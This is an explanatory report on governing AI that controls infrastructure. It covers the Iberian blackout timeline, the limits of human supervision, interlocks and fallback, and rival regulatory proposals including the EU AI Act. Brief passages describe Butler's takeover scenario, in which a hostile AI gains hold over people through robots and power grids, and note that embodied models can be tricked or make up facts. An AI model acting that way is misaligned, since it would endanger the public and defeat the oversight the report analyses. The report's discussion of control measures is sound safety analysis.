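European grids run at 50 hertz, but their frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. The table shows the main responses, and their typical times in continental Europe, when an electrical fault suddenly shuts down a large power station.

| Response | Typical time | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers | About a tenth of a second | Local devices with fixed settings |
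| Generators and batteries raise their output to stop the frequency falling | Up to 30 seconds | Local controllers |
| Relays cut off customers, if the frequency still falls too far | Under a second from the threshold | Local devices with fixed settings |
| Automatic reserves bring the frequency back towards 50 hertz | About 5 minutes | Central control software |
| Manual reserves take over | About 12 to 15 minutes | Operators |
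| Operators reroute power and restart plants | Minutes to hours | Operators |

Load shedding, or cutting off customers to save the grid, conventionally starts when the grid's frequency falls to 49.0 hertz, according to *Investigation on Default Frequency Support Settings of New Flexibilities in CE* (2024), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The study looks for settings that would let electric cars, heat pumps and other newer devices support the frequency automatically too.

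No response in the first half-minute involves an operator's decision. Even later, operators may be working from out-of-date information about the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US non-profit research institute, explains that the software that warns operators what could go wrong next typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. An operator who makes several changes between runs puts the grid in a condition the software has not yet checked.

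People can still help early in some disturbances. On 8 January 2021, a series of equipment trips split the European grid in two. Grid operators immediately responded with automatic and manual countermeasures, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) does not list AI among the causes. But its panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators reconstructed the collapse second by second, so the case shows how long people had to act.

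The problem was voltage, which on an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power, and operators can do the same by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. In Spain, operators switched these reactors by hand. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* classes this as a manual action, along with switching lines and changing transformer settings, and generators' response as automatic. Many Spanish wind and solar plants could not respond to voltage, however, because the rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output.

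In the half-hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the swings pulled the voltage down. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

In Power Magazine's account, voltages began to climb at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid.

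Operators therefore had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first major loss, and another 22 before the peninsula began to separate. The remaining reactors might have helped, but ENTSO-E found that connecting them manually took too long. Inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, usually gives a grid more time. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised.

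This is strong evidence that some protective actions cannot wait for approval. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid operators to automate the reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, for detailed analysis and perhaps a common European approach. In either version, the remedy need not involve AI, because a relay that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set value would be enough.

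Automation also caused some of the damage. Automatic devices disconnected the plants to protect them from high voltage. Power Magazine reports that some of these devices had thresholds below the required level, and others tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. A disconnection that protected one transformer raised the voltage further for every plant still connected. Because an action that protects a piece of equipment can be high-consequence for the country, a rule that lets machines take "protective" actions freely leaves much of the argument over human authority unresolved.

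Load shedding, the last line of defence, worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. EPRI adds that load shedding can sometimes make high voltage worse.

People had more time earlier in the day. The first significant voltage changes came at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI says that operators elsewhere usually respond to such signs by starting extra generators, often hydroelectric, to steady the voltage. It says it is unclear why this did not happen in Spain. It also says that operators chose emergency measures in order of cost rather than effectiveness.

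Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies, paid for that review and supplied much of its data, and they have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator. The grid operator insists that it "did not fail", Enlit reports. The official panel did not assign liability, and it also criticised power stations that gave less voltage support than the rules required. Whoever was at fault, the time for people to make useful decisions was well before 12:32.

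The blackout supports the argument that crises go beyond past experience. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example to learn from. But the operators had not seen one either. EPRI notes that many of them developed their instincts on grids dominated by large spinning generators, and that existing training simulators cannot reproduce the behaviour of newer grids. The novelty of a failure is a reason to distrust an AI system's judgement, but does not by itself justify relying on a person instead.

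### People as supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with human oversight in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than the operator. They then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly and to take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Even a motivated person struggles to watch a screen for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely controls the plant also loses track of how it is currently behaving. Yet the operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending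 on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Requiring a person to approve every action does not remove the problem. In the worked example of common-cause failure, a hypothetical company's AI adjusts the pumps at 200 stations every five minutes and makes one wrong adjustment in 10,000. One person approving all 2,400 adjustments an hour would have a second and a half for each, and would need to find about two wrong ones among the 19,200 in an eight-hour shift. The company could require approval only for large changes, but then small errors would go through unchecked.

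Supervising by alarm has a similar weakness. Suppose AI checks each of the 200 stations once a day for signs of a failing pump. It catches 19 of the 20 real faults each year and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. The operator gets about two alarms a day, but a real one only about every 19 days. After a few months, the operator could reasonably start to assume that the next alarm is false.

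In guidance on AI in operational technology written with other agencies, CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and that they may forget how to run equipment without it. CISA presents these as risks to manage and does not measure how often they occur. Sharma and Pursiainen add that even accurate advice can overwhelm an operator if there is too much of it.

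EPRI reports that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the Iberian blackout. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings on a direct-current link. They switched a single reactor six times in three hours. EPRI says that so much switching can leave operators unsure of the state of the grid, but it doesn't know which alarms they saw or what their software predicted. The record shows that the operators had a heavy workload, and it is plausible that they were overloaded.

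Operators can also get used to danger signs. EPRI describes how people stop taking a limit seriously after they have often exceeded it without harm. Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits in earlier years. Training might counter this, but Europe, unlike North America, has no common standard that grid operators must meet, and some companies train their operators entirely on the job.

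The Spanish operators lacked information that more training would not have given them. According to pv magazine, they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were providing.

Bainbridge's argument and the Spanish case concern ordinary automation, so neither shows how people perform when they supervise an AI model. Supervision could be harder with AI, because a model's fluent explanation of its advice may persuade an operator more than a flashing light would. It could also be easier if the explanation helps the operator spot a mistake. CISA recommends asking for such explanations but considers it an open question whether current methods are good enough for plant equipment.

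### Fixed limits and interlocks without AI

If people are too slow for some decisions and too inattentive for others, a plant needs protection that doesn't depend on their speed or attention. The established engineering solution is to put simple machinery between the AI and the equipment.

The cheapest protection is a fixed operating limit, a range that no command may go outside. A limit on the start level would reject the six-metre setting in the five-metre tank, whether it came from an agent's error, an attacker or a tired operator. The EU's AI Act calls for something similar where appropriate: constraints that a high-risk system cannot override. But a fixed limit also blocks some harmless settings and allows others that are dangerous in unusual weather.

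Limits also have to leave a margin before the point where damage begins. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules let voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, whereas most of Europe stops at 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which many could disconnect. A wider margin costs money because the operator has to pay for extra generators to run or leave cheap power unused. On the day of the blackout, Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units than on any other day of 2025 that EPRI reviewed.

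An interlock goes further, because it is separate from the controller. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI from the international standards bodies, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The case for keeping AI out of these functions is that an engineer can test a float switch at every water level that matters, but cannot test a learned model in every situation it might meet. The switch also works the same way regardless of why the AI went wrong.

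Interlocks cost money to buy and maintain, and they sometimes stop equipment that is working properly. On a power grid, a needless stop can be as harmful as a missed one. The devices that disconnected Spanish power plants were simple and contained no AI, yet together they helped to bring down two countries' grids. Engineers therefore have to check the settings of many interlocks against one another, which is harder than checking each one separately. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel wants grid operators to do this, and to investigate every unexpected disconnection in ordinary operation before a wrong setting contributes to a larger failure.

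The balance is usually easier to strike for a pump. If a pump stops for no reason, a tank fills slowly and somebody has time to restart the pump. The argument for interlocks that don't use AI is strongest for equipment that can stop safely. For other equipment, the interlock has to switch to a simpler controller, which the owner has to buy and maintain.

### Fallback and handover

A manual fallback protects against losing the AI to a fault, an attack or a broken connection to the supplier. CISA advises owners to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional control. It also suggests training staff to check the AI's output with separate instruments or their own senses. For example, a technician with a hand on a pump casing may feel a vibration that the software has missed.

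Fallback plans often work less well than planners expect. After the Iberian blackout, engineers tried to restore power to parts of Spain from local power stations that can start without outside electricity, a procedure known as a black start. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, and that engineers had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Phone and radio links also failed at some power stations and distribution companies. The panel wants realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public network.

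A water company would face the same costs on a smaller scale. It would have to keep its old controls working, pay people who know how to use them, and switch the AI off from time to time so they get practice. If it bought the AI to save on staff, it would lose part of that saving. A company that skips the practice has the problem Bainbridge described, where the people responsible for taking over no longer know how.

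The last safeguard is to transfer control to people before the AI faces a situation it can't handle. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a second 2024 document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on whether people can control automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes to them, how the system responds to uncertainty and how to verify all of this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from this document and the functional safety report that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

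A handover to a person is in time only if detecting the problem, alerting the person, letting them understand the situation and carrying out a response can all be done before harm occurs. The slowly filling tank has twenty hours to spare, so an operator could spend an hour on the problem. At 12:32:57 on the day of the Iberian blackout, the operators had 22 seconds. A handover to a person would have been useless then, although a handover to a fixed automatic scheme might have helped.

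An AI system can give people more time to respond by handing over control at the first sign of uncertainty. But early warnings are less reliable than late ones, so operators will take over many times when nothing is wrong, and each needless handover interrupts other work. If the threshold for handing over is too low, operators may start to ignore the handovers, as they would false pump alarms.

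## The competing proposals for rules

A water company can fit interlocks and practise manual control even if no law requires it. Participants in the debate disagree about whether the law should require such measures, and about whether rules should apply to the robot, the plant, the AI model or all three. The proposals fall into five broad positions. As an illustration, the table applies each position to a company that wants an AI agent to choose the pump levels at 200 stations, although few of the people making the proposals had such an agent in mind.

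| Position | What the company might have to do |
|---|---|
| Dedicated rules for embodied AI | Buy only a certified system, and report where it runs and what goes wrong |
| Extended product-safety and sector rules | Add the agent to the procedures it already follows for pumps and controllers |
| Rules for the whole system | Test the agent together with the sensors, pumps, interlocks and staff |
| Fewer legal barriers | Meet fewer conditions in advance, and pay for any damage afterwards |
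| A ban | Keep the agent away from the pumps |

### Dedicated rules for embodied AI

Perlo and colleagues make the fullest case for rules written for embodied AI. Today's safety certificates suit machines that do a fixed task in a fixed place, but a general-purpose robot may enter a flat, a shop or a school. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to assess such a robot.

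One proposal would have national bodies require a safety evaluation and a certificate before a system goes into public use. The system's maker would supply a model card, a document describing how the system was trained, how it scored on safety tests and where it is meant to work. A government could then forbid using the system anywhere else. Riskier systems would face harder tests and more of them, so an autonomous limousine would need more testing than a toy. The strictest version would allow only systems with a quantitative proof of safety, which researchers are still working out how to produce.

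Perlo and colleagues observe that robot makers increasingly rely on statistics to show that a machine is safe, because nobody can test it in every situation. This can take a lot of testing. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the hypothetical pump controller makes fewer than one wrong adjustment in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* adjustments would be (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. The controller would have to make about 30,000 adjustments in a row without a mistake, which would take about 104 days at one adjustment every five minutes.

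If the developer then changes the model, the count arguably has to start again. The company could finish in half a day by running the trial at all 200 stations, but it would learn only how the controller performs in half a day's weather, and it would put an unproven version on every pump at once. If the regulator trusted a simulator, testing there would be quicker and safer.

Certification also doesn't settle who pays when a certified machine hurts somebody. The fault might lie with the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer, and it is harder to assign when an owner runs a new model on an old machine. Perlo and colleagues want the law to name a responsible party in advance, as British law does for self-driving cars. They also want robots to carry a "black box" that records sensor data, and if possible the robot's reasoning, in the minutes before an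 accident. They admit that the recorder would create a new target for data theft.

### Liu's governance lag

A regulator could certify every robot and still not know how many were in use. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) considers this ignorance a bigger problem than job losses, because it can keep a government from noticing job losses, accidents or monopolies in time to act. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, defines governance lag as the delay and capability mismatch between a measurable change in deployment and a response from an institution able to deal with the effects.

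| Lag | What comes late | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Knowledge of where the machines work and which tasks they take over | Standard, regular reports from large users, integrators and platform operators |
| Institutional | Action by regulators on what they know | Duties for each company in the supply chain, in proportion to what it controls |
| Distributive | Help for workers and regions that lose income | Automatic funds for wage insurance and retraining, paid for by employers or a charge on deployment |

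Liu adds a fourth remedy, thresholds that would start a review automatically. In a warehouse, for example, a review might begin when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. It might also begin when one platform controls more than half of the automated capacity in a region. Liu presents these numbers as illustrations and has not tested them. To end the lag, a government would have to do something substantial, such as change an enforceable duty or open a formal review, rather than just make a public statement.

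The labour threshold is less suited to waterworks than to warehouses, because if the pumping stations already run without staff on site, an agent can take over all 200 with hardly any loss of working hours. The reports would be more useful, since Liu's minimum list includes the model version, the provider and the site, which a regulator needs to discover that 200 stations depend on one model and could fail together. The same list would also help an attacker, so the access controls that Liu proposes for commercial secrets would matter even more here.

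Liu acknowledges that the evidence of rapid spread is thin. Factories worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure comes from conventional industrial robotics and does not measure how many of them use general AI models. Liu treats the missing data as a reason to start counting, which seems right, but missing data is not evidence that governments are already falling behind.

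### Testing after the certificate

A certificate records how a machine performed on the day of the test. Participants at the ATxSummit in Singapore in May 2026 discussed what should happen after certification, and the regulatory news service MLex (2026) concluded that governments were being pushed towards continuous testing and monitoring rather than one-time certification alone.

The speakers the article quoted were more cautious. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University warned that software failures could spread into power grids and transport, but the article quotes no proposal from him for a testing law. Suthen Thomas Paradatheth, chief technology officer of the delivery and ride-hailing company Grab, said that Grab tests its robots in simulation, then tries a few before scaling up to hundreds, and keeps monitoring them because of the "long tail of issues that could emerge". If Grab's description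 is accurate, a company can work this way, but that does not settle whether governments should require others to do so.

### Objections to dedicated rules

Perlo and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that the market may reward safe robots without regulation, much as Apple has used privacy to sell phones. They reply that competition may also push companies to sell too early. Another is that making language models safe would make robots safe too. They agree that this would help, but point out that a malfunction during surgery could kill the patient.

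For infrastructure, the main weakness is the definition, since a law about robots would not cover a software agent that controls pumps. Lawmakers could cover any AI system with physical agency, but the law would then apply to much equipment that already has a regulator. Perlo and colleagues warn against reinventing existing policy, and much of what they propose would fill gaps in it.

### Extending the rules that industries already have

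An opinion article in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, argues that the energy and maritime industries have spent decades developing methods for managing complex risks, and that these methods can be adapted to AI. Its examples include a robot dog that carries out safety checks on an oil platform and a ferry that crosses a fjord by itself. The article also argues that occasional checks are no longer enough when a system's behaviour can change after approval, so companies have to keep documenting how it behaves.

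In electricity, this approach is already fairly detailed. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) recommends aligning AI governance with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP), particularly their requirements for access, record-keeping, recovery and changes to equipment. In practice, a grid company could treat a retrained model like a new relay setting. Someone would have to approve and record the change, and the company would need a way to reverse it.

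SAFERai.power, a project led by EPRI, is building tools that would let utilities classify an AI system by what it is used for, how much it does on its own and how serious an error would be. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand could then face lighter checks than one that opens circuit breakers. The project also plans templates for the evidence that suppliers and users should keep. It explicitly avoids creating a new general model of AI governance.

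Inspectors, engineers and managers already know these procedures, but the people who wrote the rules had other equipment in mind. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* complains that CIP-003-9, a recent update that brings some less critical grid facilities under basic security rules, does not explain how those rules apply to model files or training data. An amendment could fix an omission like that, but it is harder to adapt a safety test that assumes the same input will always produce the same response.

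Sector rules also apply only within their own sector. If many water companies' agents choose the same cheap hour to pump, a water regulator may see only lower electricity bills while a grid regulator sees a surge in demand with no obvious cause. Responsibility may be too scattered even within one sector. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* argues that utilities cannot take proper responsibility for AI agents on the US grid without unified oversight and security standards. It warns that one stolen credential could start a chain of disruptions faster than people can respond.

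### How much infrastructure is critical

Legislators who want to target the most dangerous uses of AI often rely on the term "critical infrastructure". Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024 as Congress took up the subject, argues that the US definition is far too broad for this purpose. The Mercatus Center is a free-market research centre and can be expected to oppose broad regulation, but its examples are hard to dismiss. The official sectors include perfume makers, bookbinding, casinos and 2.1 million office buildings. According to the paper's reading of government documents, three of the sixteen sectors account for more than half of the US economy.

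The Mercatus Center explains that the list of critical infrastructure grew so long because it was originally meant to help agencies and companies share information about threats. Sending a casino a warning does little harm, but a long list matters more when it is used to regulate, and Congress began attaching reporting duties to it in 2022. A Senate bill introduced in 2023 would have regulated AI with a significant effect on the direct management of critical infrastructure. Its sponsors intended the regulation to be light, but the Mercatus Center thought the bill would also cover driverless taxis and the software that cools data centres.

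The Mercatus Center proposes a much shorter list of the systems the country cannot do without. Its criticism applies less to the European Union, where governments have to identify individual critical entities. It also raises the question of whether a general security rule covering both old and new technology would protect a pump better than a rule about AI.

### Rules for the whole system

Many rules for the most advanced AI models rely on the developer testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this approach becomes less effective as more of a system's ability comes from what other people add to the model. They cite Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code and found a previously unknown software flaw.

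They call the physical version of this effect embodiment gain, the improvement in capability from connecting a model to sensors and actuators. A model that could only describe how to open a valve can now open it. Its known weaknesses also become more dangerous, because someone may now be injured when the model makes up a fact or is tricked.

A test of the model alone can miss how much the risk differs between pumping stations. The model would get the same laboratory score whether or not a station had the interlock that stops 99% of its wrong adjustments, but a station without the interlock is a hundred times more exposed to them. So the hardware around a model can reduce the danger as well as increase it, which tends to be less obvious when the effect is called "gain".

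Goemans and colleagues would give more responsibility to the company that builds the finished system when its additions make the model significantly more capable. The model's developer would help by explaining what its tests covered and by working with hardware makers. Critics can reply that the model still sets the upper limit on what a system can do, and that there are too many system builders to supervise. Goemans and colleagues accept part of this and want the new rules to complement tests of the model. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a developer that would share its responsibilities with its customers under this plan.

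They also treat embodiment as a problem that may become prominent in future, and they have not measured it. "Embodiment gain" is a useful term, but the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by putting one model into several machines and comparing the results.

### Agents that cross boundaries

Most of a plant's protections follow boundaries that engineers or regulators set in advance, such as the separation between the control network and the office. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, argues that fixed boundaries cannot contain an agent. It describes an agent that accepts a goal, gathers information, frames the problem, chooses its tools, acts, passes some of the work to other agents and stores what it has learned. The agent assembles this sequence while it runs, and each round touches every layer of the energy system, from physical equipment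 to the market. The framework therefore adds an outer layer of rules about whose action each step is and who answers for it.

That conclusion goes too far for physical equipment. A float switch is a fixed boundary that stops the pump no matter how many agents were involved in the command. The argument works better for permissions. A company may give its agent access to the pumps, then find that the agent has passed the job to another program that nobody at the company has heard of.

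In *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, Ono, the founder of a Japanese company, proposes three layers of governance, each assigned to a group of people who run the system. Executives decide how much risk to accept and what they will never leave to an algorithm. Designers turn these decisions into stop rules, safe states and points where a person has to approve. Workers on the floor can override the machine, and nobody may punish them for it. This protection matters because an operator who expects to be blamed for every needless stop will probably wait too long before a necessary one.

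### A framework with 111 controls

Rana, an independent researcher, has turned the whole-system approach into a set of controls an auditor could use. His Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) contains 111 controls in 11 risk domains. It covers AI used for tasks such as forecasting demand and coordinating small generators and batteries. Rana links the controls to NERC CIP and other existing standards, so the framework is also part of the effort to extend current rules.

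The controls apply to an AI system at seven stages. Suppose an agent at a grid company can change the voltage at which a relay disconnects a wind farm. The questions below illustrate what an auditor might ask at each stage and are not Rana's wording.

| Stage | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Govern | Who allowed it to change relay settings, and who answers for a bad one? |
| Design | What range may it choose from, and what enforces that range? |
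| Implement | Will the relay accept a command from any other account? |
| Assure | Did anybody check the new setting against those of neighbouring relays? |
| Monitor | Who finds out when the setting changes or the wind farm disconnects unexpectedly? |
| Respond | Who can suspend the agent in the middle of the night? |
| Recover | Can staff restore the old setting if the network is down? |

Nobody could answer these questions by testing the model in a laboratory, and badly chosen relay settings helped to bring down the Spanish grid without any AI. But the number of controls doesn't show how well they work. A small utility might also struggle to apply 111 controls to each AI system it buys, and could end up filling in forms instead of checking relays. Rana offers consulting on AI governance, so he has a commercial interest in utilities believing they need this much of it.

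### Removing legal barriers

The positions so far all assume that the main danger is using AI too freely, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, worries more about machines that will never be built. Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* announces the foundation's Physical Intelligence project and calls existing laws and regulations the main obstacle to building and spreading these technologies. It argues that new ideas are fragile and that, in the physical world, a surprising new use of a machine is often illegal.

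The case for urgency depends on where robots would help most. According to the announcement, automating an open-pit mine would bring little benefit, because a truck driver's wage is small compared with the cost of the fuel needed to haul a truck weighing 400 tons when loaded out of the pit. The announcement predicts far more benefit in work that requires a capable person on site, such as building houses, caring for old people, and inspecting or repairing grids, pipelines, railways and water systems. If robots could do this work cheaply, utilities could inspect water mains every week instead of waiting for them to burst. A rule that delayed the robots would also delay these benefits, a loss that accident reports would not record.

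The foundation names environmental permits and land-use law among the obstacles, but it does not propose abolishing regulation. It accepts in its announcement that there were good reasons for most of the rules, at least originally, and its project also plans to develop policies on liability and cybersecurity. A government could make it easier to build a robot factory without weakening any rule that protects people who live next to the finished robots. It would help the debate if both sides distinguished rules on building factories from rules on the robots' safety.

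Opponents can question whether law is the main obstacle. Liu expects capital costs, maintenance and the difficulty of fitting machines into existing sites to slow deployment as well, and Perlo and colleagues mention limited batteries and computing power. Liability is also a poor substitute for prevention when the damage is large. A small robotics company that causes a citywide water failure would go bankrupt long before it had compensated all the residents, who never agreed to take that risk.

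### Refusing AI a body

In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, Butler (2025) calls for an international treaty to keep AI out of the physical world. The personal essay starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which an international race to build AI ends in human extinction. Butler argues that a hostile AI far more capable than people would first need some hold over them, which robots, vehicles or power grids could provide.

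The treaty would bar AI from running or accessing infrastructure such as electricity, water, air traffic control and communications. AI could not operate aircraft, ships or road vehicles, or have a robot body. Butler accepts that today's self-driving cars may appear safer than human drivers, but thinks this would be no comfort if a superintelligent AI gained control of them.

Software updates strengthen this argument. A car sold with a harmless model may receive a much more capable model the next year, without a new purchase or a new decision by the public. If the danger comes from capability, it is risky to approve a machine based on its current model.

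The treaty is nevertheless much broader than the danger it is meant to prevent. A ban on "accessing" the water system would cover a program that can only read a gauge and warn an engineer. The treaty would also rule out self-driving cars that may save lives today, to guard against an AI that does not yet exist. And an AI could still try to act through people by persuading or paying them. Negotiations would be difficult too. MLex reported that an executive of the Chinese robot company Galbot said at the Singapore summit that Beijing was prioritizing large-scale deployment and commercial use.

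Narrower bans have more authoritative support. Perlo and colleagues ask governments to consider whether some areas of life should be entirely closed to embodied AI. They also suggest that governments could prohibit it where a person would have no practical way to intervene. T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* says a model should not make recommendations that affect the grid's reliability if nobody can explain its logic to an auditor. Applied strictly, this rule might exclude many current models even as advisers. None of these limits depends on a forecast of superintelligence, so a government could adopt them without accepting Butler's view of the future.

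### Which disagreements are about facts

Researchers could settle some of these disputes with better data. They could measure how much a model's risk changes from one machine to another. Auditors could check how many past AI failures the existing procedures would have caught. Companies that abandoned a robot project could say whether the reason was a regulation, the price or an unreliable robot. Liu's deployment reports would show how fast the machines are spreading.

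Whether a superintelligent AI will appear and turn against people is also a question of fact, but the evidence may come too late to be useful. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once everyone depends on it. Butler would act before the evidence arrives, while the Foundation for American Innovation gives more weight to what society loses by delaying AI. They probably disagree about how likely the danger is, but they could agree on that and still choose different policies.

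In the example of the 200 pumping stations, sharing a model leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes the worst day worse. Two people who accept every number in the calculation can still disagree about sharing a model, because someone who cares most about the worst day has a reason to object that someone who cares most about the average does not.

Other disagreements about values concern who should benefit and who should answer for mistakes. Liu's adjustment funds rest on the view that those who gain from automation owe something to those who lose by it. The black box proposal requires weighing the privacy of the people a robot records against the claims of the people it injures. Safety data cannot settle either question. They also cannot determine how much lower water bills would have to be to justify a slightly higher chance of a flooded street, especially when most of the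 people who save money live far from the tank.

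## What existing laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act covers some of the systems that help run water and electricity supplies, although its main duties for them do not start until December 2027 and depend on a definition that legislators rewrote in July 2026. In the United States, few binding rules mention AI in infrastructure. People who call for new rules often assume that existing law does not cover AI that controls equipment, which is mostly wrong for the European Union but closer to the truth for the United States.

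### When AI counts as a safety component

The AI Act currently defines an AI system, roughly, as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This definition includes an agent that sets pump levels, but generally not a controller that only follows a fixed rule, because such a controller infers nothing.

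Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to a legal guide to physical AI on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, the infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This is much narrower than the EU's directive on critical entities, which covers eleven sectors. The entry does not mention food production or waste water, for example, and a sewage pumping station may fall outside the "supply of water".

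The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, redefined "safety component" because legislators thought the old wording could cover too many systems. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose.

The same law excludes AI from the high-risk class if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. But another new paragraph overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that a water company installs only to cut its electricity bill could therefore still be high-risk, and somebody has to work out what would happen if it went wrong.

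Whether an AI system counts as high-risk may differ from one pumping station to the next. A bad set point that could flood a road at one station may only waste electricity at another that has a separate float switch. A company that fits interlocks therefore weakens the case for classing its AI as high-risk, which seems a sensible incentive, provided the interlocks work.

The new definition covers property as well as people, but the paragraph that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear whether an agent that could flood an empty warehouse would qualify. A recital in the original Act, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. An agent that runs the pumps fits the new definition better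 than it fits this older description.

The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Until the Commission finalises them, the company that supplies an AI system makes the first judgement. Even for a use on the Annex III list, the supplier can conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm, if it meets certain conditions. The supplier must then document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database.

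### What a high-risk system has to have

The Act divides responsibility between a provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data for training and testing
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
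- make the system log events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system and monitor how the product performs after sale

The deployer has to follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people, watch how the system performs and keep its logs.

The Act's oversight rule requires that people can understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It does not require a person to approve every action. An operator who watches 200 pumping stations and can take back control of any of them from the agent might therefore satisfy the Act, even though nobody could check all 2,400 adjustments an hour. The risk assessment is the place to judge whether one person can watch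 that many stations well.

For infrastructure, the provider assesses whether its own system complies. The European Union notes in its 2026 amendments that, among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems such as face recognition. The rules therefore don't require independent certification of an AI agent that controls pumps, although some people want it for embodied AI.

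According to Mondaq, public bodies will generally have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. But Article 27 of the EU AI Act exempts infrastructure systems from this assessment. A publicly owned water company would still have its other duties as a deployer.

### Dates, and systems already in use

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Older commentary can be misleading. For example, Mondaq's guide still gives August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products and describes the postponement as a proposal.

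| Date | What starts in the EU |
|---|---|
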